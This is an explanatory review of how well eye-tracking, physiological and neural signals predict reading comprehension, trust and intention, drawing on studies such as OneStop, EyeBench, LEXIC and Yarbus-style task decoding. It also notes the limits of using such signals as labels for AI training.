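# How reliably gaze, physiological and neural signals indicate understanding, trust and intention

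## What the signals record and how an inference from them is tested

Psychophysiology is the study of how mental states relate to bodily processes. Researchers record gaze, sweating or brain activity to estimate mental states that no instrument measures directly, such as whether a reader has understood a paragraph or whether a driver trusts an automated car. Psychologists have used this approach for decades. AI developers have since adopted the same signals, partly to measure how an AI tool affects its users and partly to collect training data without asking people for explicit judgments.

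A mental state such as confusion changes a bodily process, such as how long the eye rests on a word. A sensor turns that process into numbers, and a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a person's state from a recorded signal, uses the numbers to guess the state. To train and test the decoder, researchers also need a label, which is a record they treat as the true state, such as a quiz answer or a rating. Errors can arise at every step, but the step from mental state to bodily change is the hardest to fix, because one bodily change usually has many possible causes. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary described this problem in 1990. Even if a state always raises a signal, a raised signal indicates that state only if nothing else raises the signal, which may be true in one situation but not in another. A reader may linger on a word because it is rare, because it is interesting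 or because the reader is tired, and the eye tracker records the same few hundred milliseconds in each case.

### What each instrument measures

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film it. Software finds the pupil and the reflection on the cornea and uses them to work out the direction of gaze. It then divides the gaze positions into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second, and saccades, the jumps between them. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* (Nebe, Reutter and colleagues, 2023) recommends at least 200 readings a second. The review *Eye-Tracking in Interpreting Studies* gives 500 or 1,000 as the preferred rate for reading research, where the target is a single word.

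Spatial accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of ordinary video-based trackers at about half a degree of visual angle. On a screen 60 centimetres away that is roughly 5 millimetres, enough to move a fixation onto the neighbouring line of closely set text. Wearable trackers are less accurate. In a study of pairs of people working together 1.5 metres apart, the offsets ran from 1.73 to 3.37 degrees. A partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers stopped trying to separate them and counted any look at the face as eye contact. Data quality also differs between groups of people. Infants' recordings are noisier and have more gaps than older children's, and Niehorster and colleagues warn that this alone can produce an apparent change in fixation length with age.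 Readers can check for such problems only if a study reports them. Of the 23 studies reviewed in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, 13 did not mention checking the calibration after setting it, and 14 omitted the numerical thresholds that define a fixation.

The same camera measures the pupil, which widens with mental effort and with arousal (the general level of bodily activation). Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022), in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, name light as the main determinant of pupil size and add that movement, colour and the spread of brightness across a picture also affect it. The pupil starts to constrict about 200 milliseconds after a light appears. Dilation from effort tends to peak about a second after a clear trigger, and later when the trigger is a thought. The camera's angle distorts the measured size. Pressing a key also widens the pupil, which can reverse a result.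 People respond sooner to easy words than to hard ones, so early in a trial the easy words may appear to take more effort. Knapen, de Gee and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive and Ocular Factors Jointly Determine Pupil Responses under Equiluminance*, kept the display constant and played sounds. The pupil responded to surprise, but its responses to blinks and eye movements were larger.

Skin conductance is how easily the skin carries a small current. It rises with the activity of sweat glands, which the sympathetic nervous system controls. It drifts slowly with general arousal and the regulation of body heat, while a brief response comes about one second after a particular event. Responses to events less than four seconds apart overlap and are hard to separate. Nebe and colleagues list room temperature, humidity, time of day, medication and age among the influences to control. Anything new,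 surprising or arousing can set off a response, so its size gives little indication of the kind of reaction. Responses also shrink with repetition, which limits how much noise researchers can remove by averaging. In one learning experiment that Nebe and colleagues cite, adding trials did not generally make the measure more reliable.

EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes within milliseconds but locates them poorly, because currents spread through the head and each electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Eye movements, blinks and tension in the jaw or forehead produce voltages that can obscure those of the brain. Filtering and statistical separation remove much of this interference but seldom all of it, so a decoder trained on badly cleaned EEG may be detecting eye movements instead of brain activity. The brain's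 response to a single event is also small compared with its ongoing activity. Researchers usually average many trials to detect the response, but a system that must react to each event as it happens cannot do this.

The two remaining methods rely on changes in blood flow. Active brain tissue draws in oxygenated blood over several seconds, and fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) maps the change throughout the brain. Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, recorded an image every 1.2 seconds, divided into cubes 2.4 millimetres wide. They measured the response to a word from the images taken 4.7 to 7.1 seconds after it appeared. Head movement, heartbeat and breathing add noise, as do caffeine and nicotine, which affect the brain and its blood flow.

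fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) shines light through the scalp and calculates changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface from what comes back. It is portable, but the light crosses the scalp on its way in and out, and Kirilina, Jelzow and colleagues (2012), in *The physiological origin of task-evoked systemic artefacts in functional near infrared spectroscopy*, caution that a task can change blood flow in the scalp itself, which researchers may then mistake for brain activity. Breathing can fall into step with evenly spaced tasks and create the same illusion, according to Yücel, v. Lühmann and colleagues (2021), in *Best practices for fNIRS publications*. Hair gets in the way as well. *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality* reports weaker signals through dark, thick or coarse hair, mainly at the side and back of the head, so a study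 that discards poor recordings may end up with an unrepresentative group.

### Reverse inference and Bayes' rule

Even a clean recording leaves the problem of many causes. Reverse inference means reasoning from a bodily or brain signal back to the mental state that may have produced it. In 2006 the psychologist Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an epidemic of it in brain imaging. In one of his examples, researchers scanned people who were punishing cheats in an economic game, saw activity in the striatum, a region that other studies had linked to reward, and concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. As a deduction this fails, since the striatum may be active for other reasons. As evidence it may still count for something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

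P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ [P(signal | state) × P(state) + P(signal | no state) × P(no state)]

P(state) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone looks at the signal. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of the state after seeing the signal equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of P(signal | state) to P(signal | no state). This ratio, called the Bayes factor, measures how selective the signal is.

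Poldrack tested the inference from brain activity to mental function on one of the best-known pairings in neuroscience, Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, and language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that area. Of the 869 comparisons that involved language, 166 (19.1 percent) showed activity there, as did 199 (8.5 percent) of the 2,353 others. The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. Seeing the activity should therefore raise an estimate that a task engages language from 50 percent to 69 percent, or from 10 percent to only 20. By the usual convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

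Narrowing the cube to 4 millimetres raised the factor to 4.5, and widening it to 40 millimetres lowered it to 1.7. These values are best read as an illustration, because they depend on what researchers published and on the database's coarse categories, such as "language". Poldrack also points out that the same limits apply to inference from any observable data, including behaviour.

Combining many channels in a decoder is in effect an attempt to get a larger Bayes factor than a single region or electrode can provide. The decoder's hit rate replaces the 19.1 percent, and its false-alarm rate replaces the 8.5 percent. The prior still matters just as much, which is why base rates are so important in lie detection.

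### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Noise sets a further limit. If a measure ranks people differently every time they take it, it cannot track any lasting difference between them. Test-retest reliability expresses how well the ranking holds up, usually as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which can be thought of as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. By convention, values under 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 excellent. Unreliability in either the signal or the label shrinks the correlation between them, by a formula that Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, give in an appendix:

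observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of label)

Suppose that activity in some brain region truly correlates with comprehension at 0.60, that the brain measure has a reliability of 0.40 and that the comprehension quiz has one of 0.80. The square root of 0.32 is about 0.57, so a study would observe a correlation of about 0.34. Even a perfect true correlation would show up as only 0.57. (Nebe and colleagues state that a correlation cannot exceed the smaller of the two reliabilities, here 0.40. That is stricter than the formula warrants.)

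The figure of 0.40 is realistic. Elliott and colleagues pooled published studies in which people did the same fMRI task twice, and found an average ICC of 0.397 in studies that reported every coefficient they calculated. The average was 0.705 in studies that reported only coefficients above some threshold, which shows how much selective reporting can inflate the estimate. The team then analysed two newer data sets, with 45 and 20 people and 11 tasks between them. In the brain regions the tasks were meant to engage, ICCs ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The scanners did not cause these low values, since average cortical thickness, measured in the same people, had an ICC above 0.93. At a reliability of 0.397, a study needs more than 214 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and the median fMRI study had 28.5. Behavioural measures can be much more reliable. *The YOUth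 cohort study* found an ICC of 0.85 for performance on a task of holding back a response, but 0.44 and 0.52 for brain measures from the same task.

Freund and colleagues dispute the pessimistic interpretation of low reliability estimates. The usual calculation averages each person's trials, which leaves some trial-to-trial noise in the scores and lowers the reliability estimate. They instead used a hierarchical model, which estimates that noise separately, on data from 27 people who each did several hundred trials of a colour-naming task in each of six sessions. Estimated reliability was near its maximum in many frontal and parietal regions. This is good evidence that stable differences between people exist, but it is less useful for decoding a new person's signals from a handful of trials, because the recording still contains the noise that the model separates out.

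Trust and comprehension change from minute to minute, so a signal that tracks them should change too. *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses* describes ten monthly scans of the same people as they responded to emotional cues. Differences between people were not stable from month to month, but responses were more consistent within a session, and each person's own fluctuations across sessions accounted for almost half the variance. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* likewise reports very low test-retest reliability over days, although the two halves of a session agreed acceptably. Low test-retest reliability therefore counts heavily against using a signal to rank people, but much less against using it to follow one person through a session. It also suggests that a decoder may need recalibrating after a few days.

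The other signals have no comparable single figure. Nebe and colleagues note that the measurement error of EEG responses varies so much with the component, the number of trials and the scoring method that each study should report its own error.

### How to score a decoder

Plain accuracy is misleading when one outcome is common. If readers answer 80 percent of questions correctly, a program that always outputs "understood" is right 80 percent of the time without detecting anything. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class, so the same program scores 100 percent on the understood cases, zero on the others, and 50 percent overall. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC requires no cut-off between "yes"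 and "no", it is convenient for comparing decoders, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a user would face at the cut-off they choose.

The value of a decoder's test score depends on which data the researchers kept out of training. If recordings from one person appear in both the training and the test set, the decoder may identify the person, by a slow reading pace or a sweaty palm, and output that person's usual answer. Testing on held-out people prevents this. Held-out material is needed too, because a difficult passage that most readers fail leaves its own pattern of line lengths and word positions in the gaze record, and a decoder trained on that passage can predict failure without detecting anything about the reader. The most demanding test holds out both people and material. This is the relevant test for a product meant to work on strangers reading new text, and scores tend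 to be lower on it.

Two controls help show where a decoder's success comes from. The first is a content-only baseline, a model that receives the text, image or task but no signal from the person. Because some passages are harder than others and some images please nearly everybody, such a model can do well by predicting the average response. Only the decoder's improvement over this baseline reflects information about the individual, and in reading research, text-only models have performed strongly against decoders that use gaze. The second is a noise control, in which researchers run the same decoder on random numbers instead of the recording. If the score barely changes, the decoder was using something else, such as the order of the trials or hints in its other inputs. Some EEG decoders have scored about as well on random numbers as on real EEG.

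### The label as a proxy, and its use in AI training

All of these scores measure agreement with the label, and the label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of a state they cannot observe directly. For emotional arousal, Nebe and colleagues treat a self-report as one more imperfect measure alongside an EEG response and activity in the amygdala. Quiz answers are also imperfect measures of understanding. A reader who understood nothing can guess the answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time, and one who understood everything may have forgotten a detail by the end of the page. Ratings of trust depend on how people use the scale and on what they think the experimenter hopes to hear.

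Errors in the labels can make a decoder seem less or more accurate than it is. If one in ten binary labels is wrong at random, a decoder that always identifies the true state would score only 90 percent. If the errors are systematic, a decoder can score well by reproducing them. For example, when quiz answers serve as labels for comprehension, a decoder may predict them accurately from signs of tiredness and still measure comprehension poorly.

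Systematic errors have further consequences when the label is used to train an AI system. Developers commonly show people two outputs from a model and record which they prefer. They use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each output a score r and estimates the probability that a person prefers A to B as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then train the original model to produce outputs with higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference.

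Gaze or EEG data can be an extra input that helps a reward model predict people's stated choices, or it can replace those choices. When it is an extra input, the stated choices remain available as a check. When it replaces them, a decoder that misclassifies surprise as approval will label the surprising output in a pair as preferred, and training will make such outputs more frequent.

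## Eye movements and reading comprehension

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed that readers keep their eyes on a word for as long as they are processing it. If this eye-mind assumption held exactly, the fixation time on each word would equal its processing time, and an eye tracker could show where a reader had difficulty.

On average, readers look longer at words that should be harder to read. In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles. Participants spent an average of about 302 milliseconds in total on each word they looked at. Each extra letter added 12.7 milliseconds. Halving a word's probability given the words before it, as estimated by the language model GPT-2, added 6.7 milliseconds, and halving its overall frequency in English added 2.0. Readers therefore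 look at an eight-letter word about 50 milliseconds longer than at an equally common and predictable four-letter word. Other large reading datasets show the same three effects.

The strict version of the assumption does not hold in the same recordings. Readers never looked directly at 36 percent of the words. A difficult word can also slow the eyes after they have moved on, so the researchers included the previous word in their calculations. Fixation times are therefore an imprecise measure even of word recognition, and a reader can recognise every word in a sentence and still not understand it.

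The extreme case is mindless reading, in which the eyes move along the lines while the reader thinks about something else. In 2010, Erik Reichle and colleagues tracked the eye movements of four people reading all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* and recorded when their minds wandered. In these four readers, fixations during mindless reading were longer and depended less on how common each word was. But difficult passages also lengthen fixations, and the weaker effect of word frequency is visible only when averaged over many words.

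Reading speed is no better a guide to comprehension. Berzak and colleagues found no relationship between readers' speed and their comprehension scores. *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension* (Mézière, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2002 study in which university students read texts to summarise them. The worst summaries tended to come from students who read slowly from left to right and seldom went back, and the best from students who also read slowly but returned to the headings.

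### The OneStop data set

Until recently, researchers had too little data to test whether gaze could reveal comprehension of a particular passage. OneStop, the data set behind the word effects above, is much larger than its predecessors. It uses 30 *Guardian* articles, divided into 162 paragraphs of about 109 words, each with three multiple-choice questions (486 in all). Each of the 360 participants read ten articles (54 paragraphs) and answered one question per paragraph, for a total of 19,440 answers. The question appeared on a new screen straight after the paragraph, which kept forgetting to a minimum. Readers could not go back to the text, which separated reading from searching for an answer.

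Half of the participants read each paragraph without knowing what the question would be. The other half saw the question first, but not the possible answers. Those who saw the question first spent less time on the articles (23.1 minutes against 28.9) and answered more questions correctly (86.9 percent against 81.2). *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (Malmaud, Levy and Berzak, 2020), an early analysis of these recordings, found that readers who knew the question fixated longer on the parts of the text most relevant to it. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports fairly high accuracy in telling the two kinds of reading apart.

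The wrong answers are also informative because the question writers designed each wrong option to a set pattern. One is a plausible misreading of the passage that contains the answer, another draws on a different part of the paragraph, and the third has no support in the text. In ordinary reading, when readers had not seen the question in advance, they chose these options 10.3, 5.8 and 2.7 percent of the time, respectively.

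OneStop's recording conditions were about as good as they get, so if decoders do badly on it, the eye tracker is unlikely to be the reason. The tracker took 1,000 readings a second, and the average calibration error was 0.24 degrees, or roughly seven-tenths of a letter's width. The text was triple-spaced so that fixations would seldom land on the wrong line, and in a hand check of 1,296 fixations, fewer than 4 percent had done so.

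### Predicting a single answer

*Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used OneStop to test whether a decoder could predict, from a person's gaze over a single paragraph, whether that person would answer a question about it correctly. Most earlier studies set easier tasks. They predicted total scores over several questions, often only as high or low, and nearly all trained and tested on the same readers or texts. Studies that held out readers or texts tended to score at chance. As far as Shubi and colleagues knew, nobody had compared such a decoder with a model given only the text.

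How accurately gaze predicts comprehension can depend heavily on the details of the task. In a 2014 experiment with 39 students, reviewed by Mézière and colleagues, a neural network predicted answers with 79 to 89 percent accuracy when students could see the questions before or during reading, but with 49 percent accuracy when the questions came only afterwards. The network had probably learned to detect a successful search for the answer, which is much easier to detect from gaze than understanding.

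Shubi and colleagues compared eight models that used gaze. Some used only averages, such as reading speed and mean fixation length. Others combined gaze with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that converts text into numerical representations. One of the new designs, MAG-QEye, shifts RoBERTa's representation of each word according to how the reader looked at it. The text-only baseline was RoBERTa with just the paragraph and the question. The team trained every model on most of the data and tested it on new readers, new articles, and new readers with new articles. The table gives balanced accuracy for ordinary reading, in percent, where guessing scores 50.

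| Input to the model | New readers, familiar texts | Familiar readers, new texts | Both new | All test trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63.1 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Averages of gaze only | 50.8 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Text and gaze (MAG-QEye) | 64.1 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 59.2 |

MAG-QEye had the best overall score, beating the text-only model by half a percentage point. For readers who saw the question first, the best combined model scored 58.0 percent and the text-only model 57.1 percent. Across both reading conditions and every way of dividing the test data, gaze models were compared with the text-only model 64 times. Only two comparisons showed a significant improvement at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce.

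The text-only model does best on familiar texts, because its training data include other people's answers to the same questions and it can learn which questions are hard. If readers got half of the questions right 90 percent of the time and the other half 70 percent of the time, a model that predicted success on the easier half and failure on the harder half would correctly identify 75 percent of the wrong answers and 56 percent of the right ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 66 percent, even though it made the same prediction for every reader on a given question. On new texts the model has to estimate difficulty from the wording alone, and its score falls to about 55.

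If the decoder were 59.2 percent accurate on both right and wrong answers, an alarm (a prediction that the answer is wrong) would have a Bayes factor of 59.2 ÷ 40.8, or about 1.45. That is lower than the 2.3 that Poldrack calculated for Broca's area and language. With 18.8 percent of answers wrong, an alarm would raise the probability of a wrong answer to 25 percent. A tutoring program that interrupted the reader at each alarm would therefore do so needlessly three times out of four. Most of the decoder's skill would also still come from the text.

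Shubi and colleagues also had the models predict which of the four options a reader would choose, with the options as an additional input. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On new texts in ordinary reading, the text-only model was right 25.3 percent of the time and the best gaze model 29.4 percent. For readers who saw the question first, the figures were 25.0 and 30.3 percent. These differences are statistically significant, so gaze over a single paragraph contains a little information about what a reader took from it.

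### EyeBench and LEXIC

*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of comparison into a public benchmark. It covers seven prediction tasks in six data sets and tests every model on the same held-out readers and texts. Its main measure for yes-or-no tasks is AUROC. On the ordinary-reading half of OneStop, EyeBench lists 0.611 for text alone and 0.629 for the best model that combines text and gaze, which again uses the MAG design.

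Two other data sets give similar results. In SB-SAT, 95 people read English passages from a university admission test, and in PoTeC, 75 people read German texts. The best combined models beat text alone by 0.015 on SB-SAT and by 0.027 on PoTeC. These margins are probably somewhat too large, because each comes from whichever of about a dozen models scored highest.

The results by test condition confirm that the text-only model's score comes from familiar texts. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, it scores 0.671 for new readers of familiar texts but only 0.437 for new texts. In EyeBench's *PoTeC RC* results, the figures are 0.625 and 0.482. A score below 0.5 means that what the model had learned about difficulty misled it on new texts, which can easily happen when a data set has only about 20 questions. The best gaze model in each data set scored about 0.56 on new texts. In PoTeC, that model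 was a simple regression on gaze averages, with no access to the text.

Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *LEXIC*, tried to extract more information from gaze without using a language model. Their decoder, a small recurrent network, processes the fixations in order, using each one's duration, position and pupil size, and the length and frequency of the fixated word. On OneStop it scored 0.529 on unseen texts and 0.554 on unseen readers.

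An older network that uses only gaze scored 0.496 in both conditions, so LEXIC is an improvement. With unseen readers and unseen texts together, however, LEXIC scored 0.520, which was not significantly different from the older network. Part of its 0.554 for unseen readers may also come from item difficulty, because the lengths and frequencies of the words in a paragraph help to identify it. Without these word features, the score drops to 0.521. Lee and colleagues did not test the word features without the gaze data, which would have shown whether item difficulty contributed.

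LEXIC takes 1.4 milliseconds per paragraph on a laptop processor, and its developers envision using it in reading apps on consumer devices. But they tested it on laboratory recordings, and a webcam would provide much poorer data.

### Lasting traits and overall scores

The top AUROC in EyeBench for detecting dyslexia in readers of Danish is 0.834. It was achieved by the older gaze-only network that LEXIC improved on, but the same network scores 0.497 for comprehension on OneStop. In both tasks, its inputs are the position and duration of each fixation and the size of the pupil.

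Dyslexia is a lasting trait that affects every line a person reads, so the evidence accumulates throughout the recording, whereas the evidence that someone misunderstood one fact may amount to a few fixations. Text difficulty does not help identify dyslexic readers, and the text-only model has an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance. In EyeBench's *CopCo TYP* breakdown, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) scores 0.915 for readers it has already seen but 0.801 for new readers of familiar texts, because it had partly learned to recognise individuals. The gaze-only network scores 0.853 for new readers, and 0.749 when the texts are new as well. These figures are rough because the data set includes only 57 people.

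Gaze also reflects language proficiency. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) reports correlations of up to about 0.60 between second-language readers' eye movements and their scores on English tests. Reading speed alone does nearly as well on one of these, the LexTALE vocabulary test, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.59. In a similar EyeBench task with 1,098 readers, gaze reduces the typical error in predicting a vocabulary score from 12.45 to 10.09 points out of 100. Gaze helps less in predicting general comprehension skill, where the error falls only from 2.66 to 2.51 on a ten-point scale.

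The best evidence that gaze can measure comprehension comes from studies that predict a person's overall test score. In a 2023 study, Mézière and colleagues gave 79 adults three standard reading tests and found that eye movements and reading speed explained 29 to 46 percent of the variance in their scores. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.54 to 0.68, which is strong for psychology.

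Their 2025 study used eye movements recorded during reading without a test to predict how well people recalled other stories. Sixty-two adults read three short stories of about 950 words each with no further task, then six more that they had to retell. The researchers divided each story into 163 to 250 propositions, or small units of meaning, and counted how many each person recalled. The average was 28 percent. Nine measures from the read-only stories, including reading speed, the length of fixations and jumps, and the rate of backward jumps, together explained 36 percent of the variance in recall, a correlation of 0.60. Speed alone explained 10 percent.

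The 36 percent figure describes how well the model fits the people whose data went into it, and it would probably be lower for new people. With the 58 readers left after exclusions, nine measures unrelated to recall would be expected to explain about 16 percent of the variance in an ordinary regression. However, Mézière and colleagues checked their models by leaving out one data point at a time, and adding the eye-movement measures to speed improved predictions for the omitted data, so the relationship is real but its size is uncertain.

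In the main analysis, the gaze data and the recall scores came from different stories, so the gaze data must have reflected something about the people rather than whether they understood the stories they retold. Gaze on the last three stories explained 29 percent of the variance in recall of those stories, and gaze on earlier stories explained almost as much, 26 or 27 percent. Each person's recall was also very consistent, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between sets of stories, so a measure of general ability or effort would be enough to predict it.

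The direction of the effects also changes from test to test. In the 2023 study, faster reading predicted better scores on two tests and worse scores on the third, in which people read aloud and could not look back at the text. In the 2025 study, faster readers recalled less. More time on each word went with better recall of stories but worse scores on the reading-aloud test. Mézière and colleagues suggest that readers adapt to each test's demands, and that speed partly reflects motivation and attention. A decoder calibrated on one comprehension test could rank readers the wrong way round on another.

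### Why single answers are hard to predict

Shubi and colleagues offered three possible explanations for their weak results. The models may make poor use of the gaze data, the data may contain too few wrong answers to learn from, or gaze may hold too little information about comprehension at this level of detail.

The weak results are partly due to the models. One of the networks in EyeBench scores almost exactly 0.5, or chance level, on nearly every yes-or-no task, which suggests that it never learned anything. With the same gaze data as the older network and no word features, LEXIC's redesigned network scored about 0.025 higher on unseen texts and on unseen readers, so the older network had failed to use some of the information in the gaze data. But the gains are small, and researchers have tried well over a dozen designs, from simple regressions to large language models with gaze as an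 extra input. The older network's success with dyslexia also shows that a fairly simple model can find a strong pattern in gaze when there is one.

In ordinary reading, OneStop has only 1,828 wrong answers among 9,718 trials, and a model could need many more to learn a subtle pattern that differs from reader to reader. The shortage also makes the hardest test, where both reader and text are new, imprecise. Each of LEXIC's ten test sets for this case has about 97 trials, of which some 18 are wrong answers, and the AUROC varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.071. The average of 0.520 is therefore compatible with no skill, and also with a score of about 0.56. More data would narrow this range but would be unlikely to raise the average to 0.8. The same wrong answers were enough for the text-only model to learn which questions are hard.

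Random guesses and occasional slips in the quiz answers used as labels cannot explain the decoder's balanced accuracy of 59 percent. If readers guessed at random when they understood nothing, a score of 81.2 percent correct means that they understood about 75 percent of the time and guessed correctly another 6 percent. A decoder that detected understanding perfectly would still have a balanced accuracy of 96 percent against such labels. If readers who understood also answered wrongly one time in twenty, it would score 86 percent.

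The main limit is probably the information in the gaze itself. Most of the variation in fixation times comes from the words and the reader's habits. In ordinary reading, the reader doesn't know which fact the question will ask about, and so has no reason to look at that part of the paragraph differently. In 55 percent of the wrong answers, the reader picked the option based on a misreading of the relevant passage. Such a reader may well have looked at the right sentence for a normal length of time and drawn the wrong conclusion, perhaps without noticing any difficulty. Gaze should be better at revealing that someone skipped the sentence. Gaze would be similarly ambiguous when someone reads a chatbot's answer, because a long look at a false claim could mean doubt, interest or acceptance.

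## Gaze as a sign of intention and awareness

People look at what they need for the task at hand, so a gaze recording may show what someone is trying to do even when it shows little about what they have understood. The best-known demonstration is by the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967. Yarbus showed one viewer Ilya Repin's *They Did Not Expect Him*, a painting of a revolutionary coming home from exile. The viewer saw it seven times, for three minutes each, with a day or two between viewings. The viewer first looked at it freely, then had a different task in each of the other six viewings: estimating the family's wealth, giving the people's ages, guessing what the family had been doing before the visitor arrived, remembering the clothes, remembering where everyone and everything was, and estimating how long the visitor had been away.

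Eye paths changed markedly with the task. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) reports that they differed more between tasks than among seven people who viewed the painting without instructions. Yarbus concluded that the eyes settle on whatever carries useful information for the viewer's purpose.

The evidence was limited because it came from a single person, who sat with their head clamped and an optical device attached to the eyeball. It also concerned how the task affected gaze, whereas inferring an unknown task from gaze is a reverse inference.

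### Decoding a viewer's task

In 2012 Michelle Greene, Tommy Liu and Jeremy Wolfe tested that inference. Viewers looked at photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks, which Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015) list as memorising the picture or judging the decade it came from, how well the people in it knew each other, or how wealthy they were. Greene's team then gave several classifiers summary measures of each recording, such as the number of fixations, their average length, the size of the jumps between them and the share of the picture they covered. The classifiers identified the task 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Viewing for a full minute did not help, and human judges who studied the gaze paths also failed. The same measures identified the photograph and the viewer at above-chance rates, so the recordings were not simply too noisy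 to use.

Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same recordings and reached 34.12 percent accuracy. They also ran a new experiment in which 21 people viewed 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, under Yarbus's seven instructions. Their classifier identified the instruction 24.21 percent of the time, against 14.29 percent for guessing. Both results are far too good to be luck, but the predictions are still poor, since the first classifier was wrong about two times in three and the second about three times in four.

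The two teams got different results from the same data largely because they gave their classifiers different information. Greene's measures mostly described how the eyes moved. Borji and Itti added where the eyes went, using the first five fixations and a map of fixation density across the picture. This matters because, as the review *The Changing Landscape* reports, the task changes where people look but may not change how long their fixations last. Kanan and colleagues, in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, reached 37.9 percent accuracy on the same recordings by analysing fixations in sequence instead of averaging over them. Another team clustered the fixations, modelled how the eyes moved between clusters, and reached 59.64 percent.

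So a decoder's failure is weak evidence that a signal lacks information. But the best of many scores is probably somewhat too high, as in EyeBench.

The choice of tasks also matters. All four of Greene's tasks can draw the eyes to faces and clothes. *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021) lists an experiment that reached 84 percent accuracy, against 33 percent for guessing, with three tasks that made different demands on language. Viewers searched a scene, named the objects in it or described it. Some other studies scored above 80 percent by including reading among the tasks. Cole and colleagues object that eye movements along straight lines reveal that there is text on the screen, not the viewer's state of mind. When tasks differ only in meaning, classifiers tend to confuse them. Cole and colleagues collected data from two groups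 of students who searched pictures for a letter, memorised them or rated how pleasant they were. Their network mistook memorising for another task more often than it did searching or rating.

Fačevicová and colleagues studied Repin's painting again, with 144 viewers and a modern eye tracker. They divided the painting into seven regions, such as the man, the children and the furniture, and measured the share of viewing time each person spent on each region. A simple statistical classifier used these shares to identify the viewer's task correctly 51.7 percent of the time, about three and a half times the rate for guessing. This worked because the task affected where people looked. When estimating how long the visitor had been away, viewers spent more than half of their time looking at him, compared with an average of 20 percent across all tasks. The classifier often confused remembering clothes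 with judging ages, which both require looking at each person in turn.

This score is twice Borji and Itti's for the same seven instructions, but it comes from an easier test. Everyone looked at the same painting, so the classifier could learn where in it the answer to each question lay, and it would need retraining for a new painting. All viewers also followed the instructions in the same order. They knew the painting well by the seventh viewing, which may have changed where they looked regardless of the instruction.

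### Gaze before action

Gaze is a better guide to intention when the person is about to do something with their hands. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* describes studies that combined eye tracking with records of head movements and actions while people made tea, made sandwiches or copied patterns of coloured blocks. In the tea-making study, by Michael Land and colleagues in 1999, people typically looked at the next object about half a second before their hands began to work on it. In the block-copying task, people usually looked at the pattern once to get a block's colour and again, after picking up a matching block, to see where it went. They rarely looked at anything irrelevant. Someone making tea who looks at the kettle is therefore probably about to use it, whereas a person might look at a face in a painting for many reasons.

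Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015), in *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, used gaze to predict people's requests before they made them. One person played a customer, who wore eye-tracking glasses and asked aloud for sandwich ingredients, one at a time, from the 23 on a table. Another person played the worker and added each one to the sandwich. The researchers trained a classifier on features such as how often, how long and how recently the customer had looked at each ingredient. It predicted the next request correctly 76 percent of the time, on average about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke.

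Random guessing would have been right 4 to 11 percent of the time, depending on how many ingredients remained. A stricter baseline, picking the ingredient the customer had looked at last, was right about 65 percent of the time, so most of the classifier's success needed no learned model of gaze patterns. The classifier had trouble when a customer wavered between two ingredients or asked for one without looking at it first. The study's label is unusually good because a spoken request a second or two later is close to direct evidence of what the person wanted.

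Huang and Mutlu then tested the method on a robot arm in 2016. The robot tracked the customer's gaze and started to move towards the ingredient it predicted. It responded about 2.5 seconds sooner on average than a robot that waited for the spoken request. A wrong prediction mattered little here because the robot could change direction once the customer spoke.

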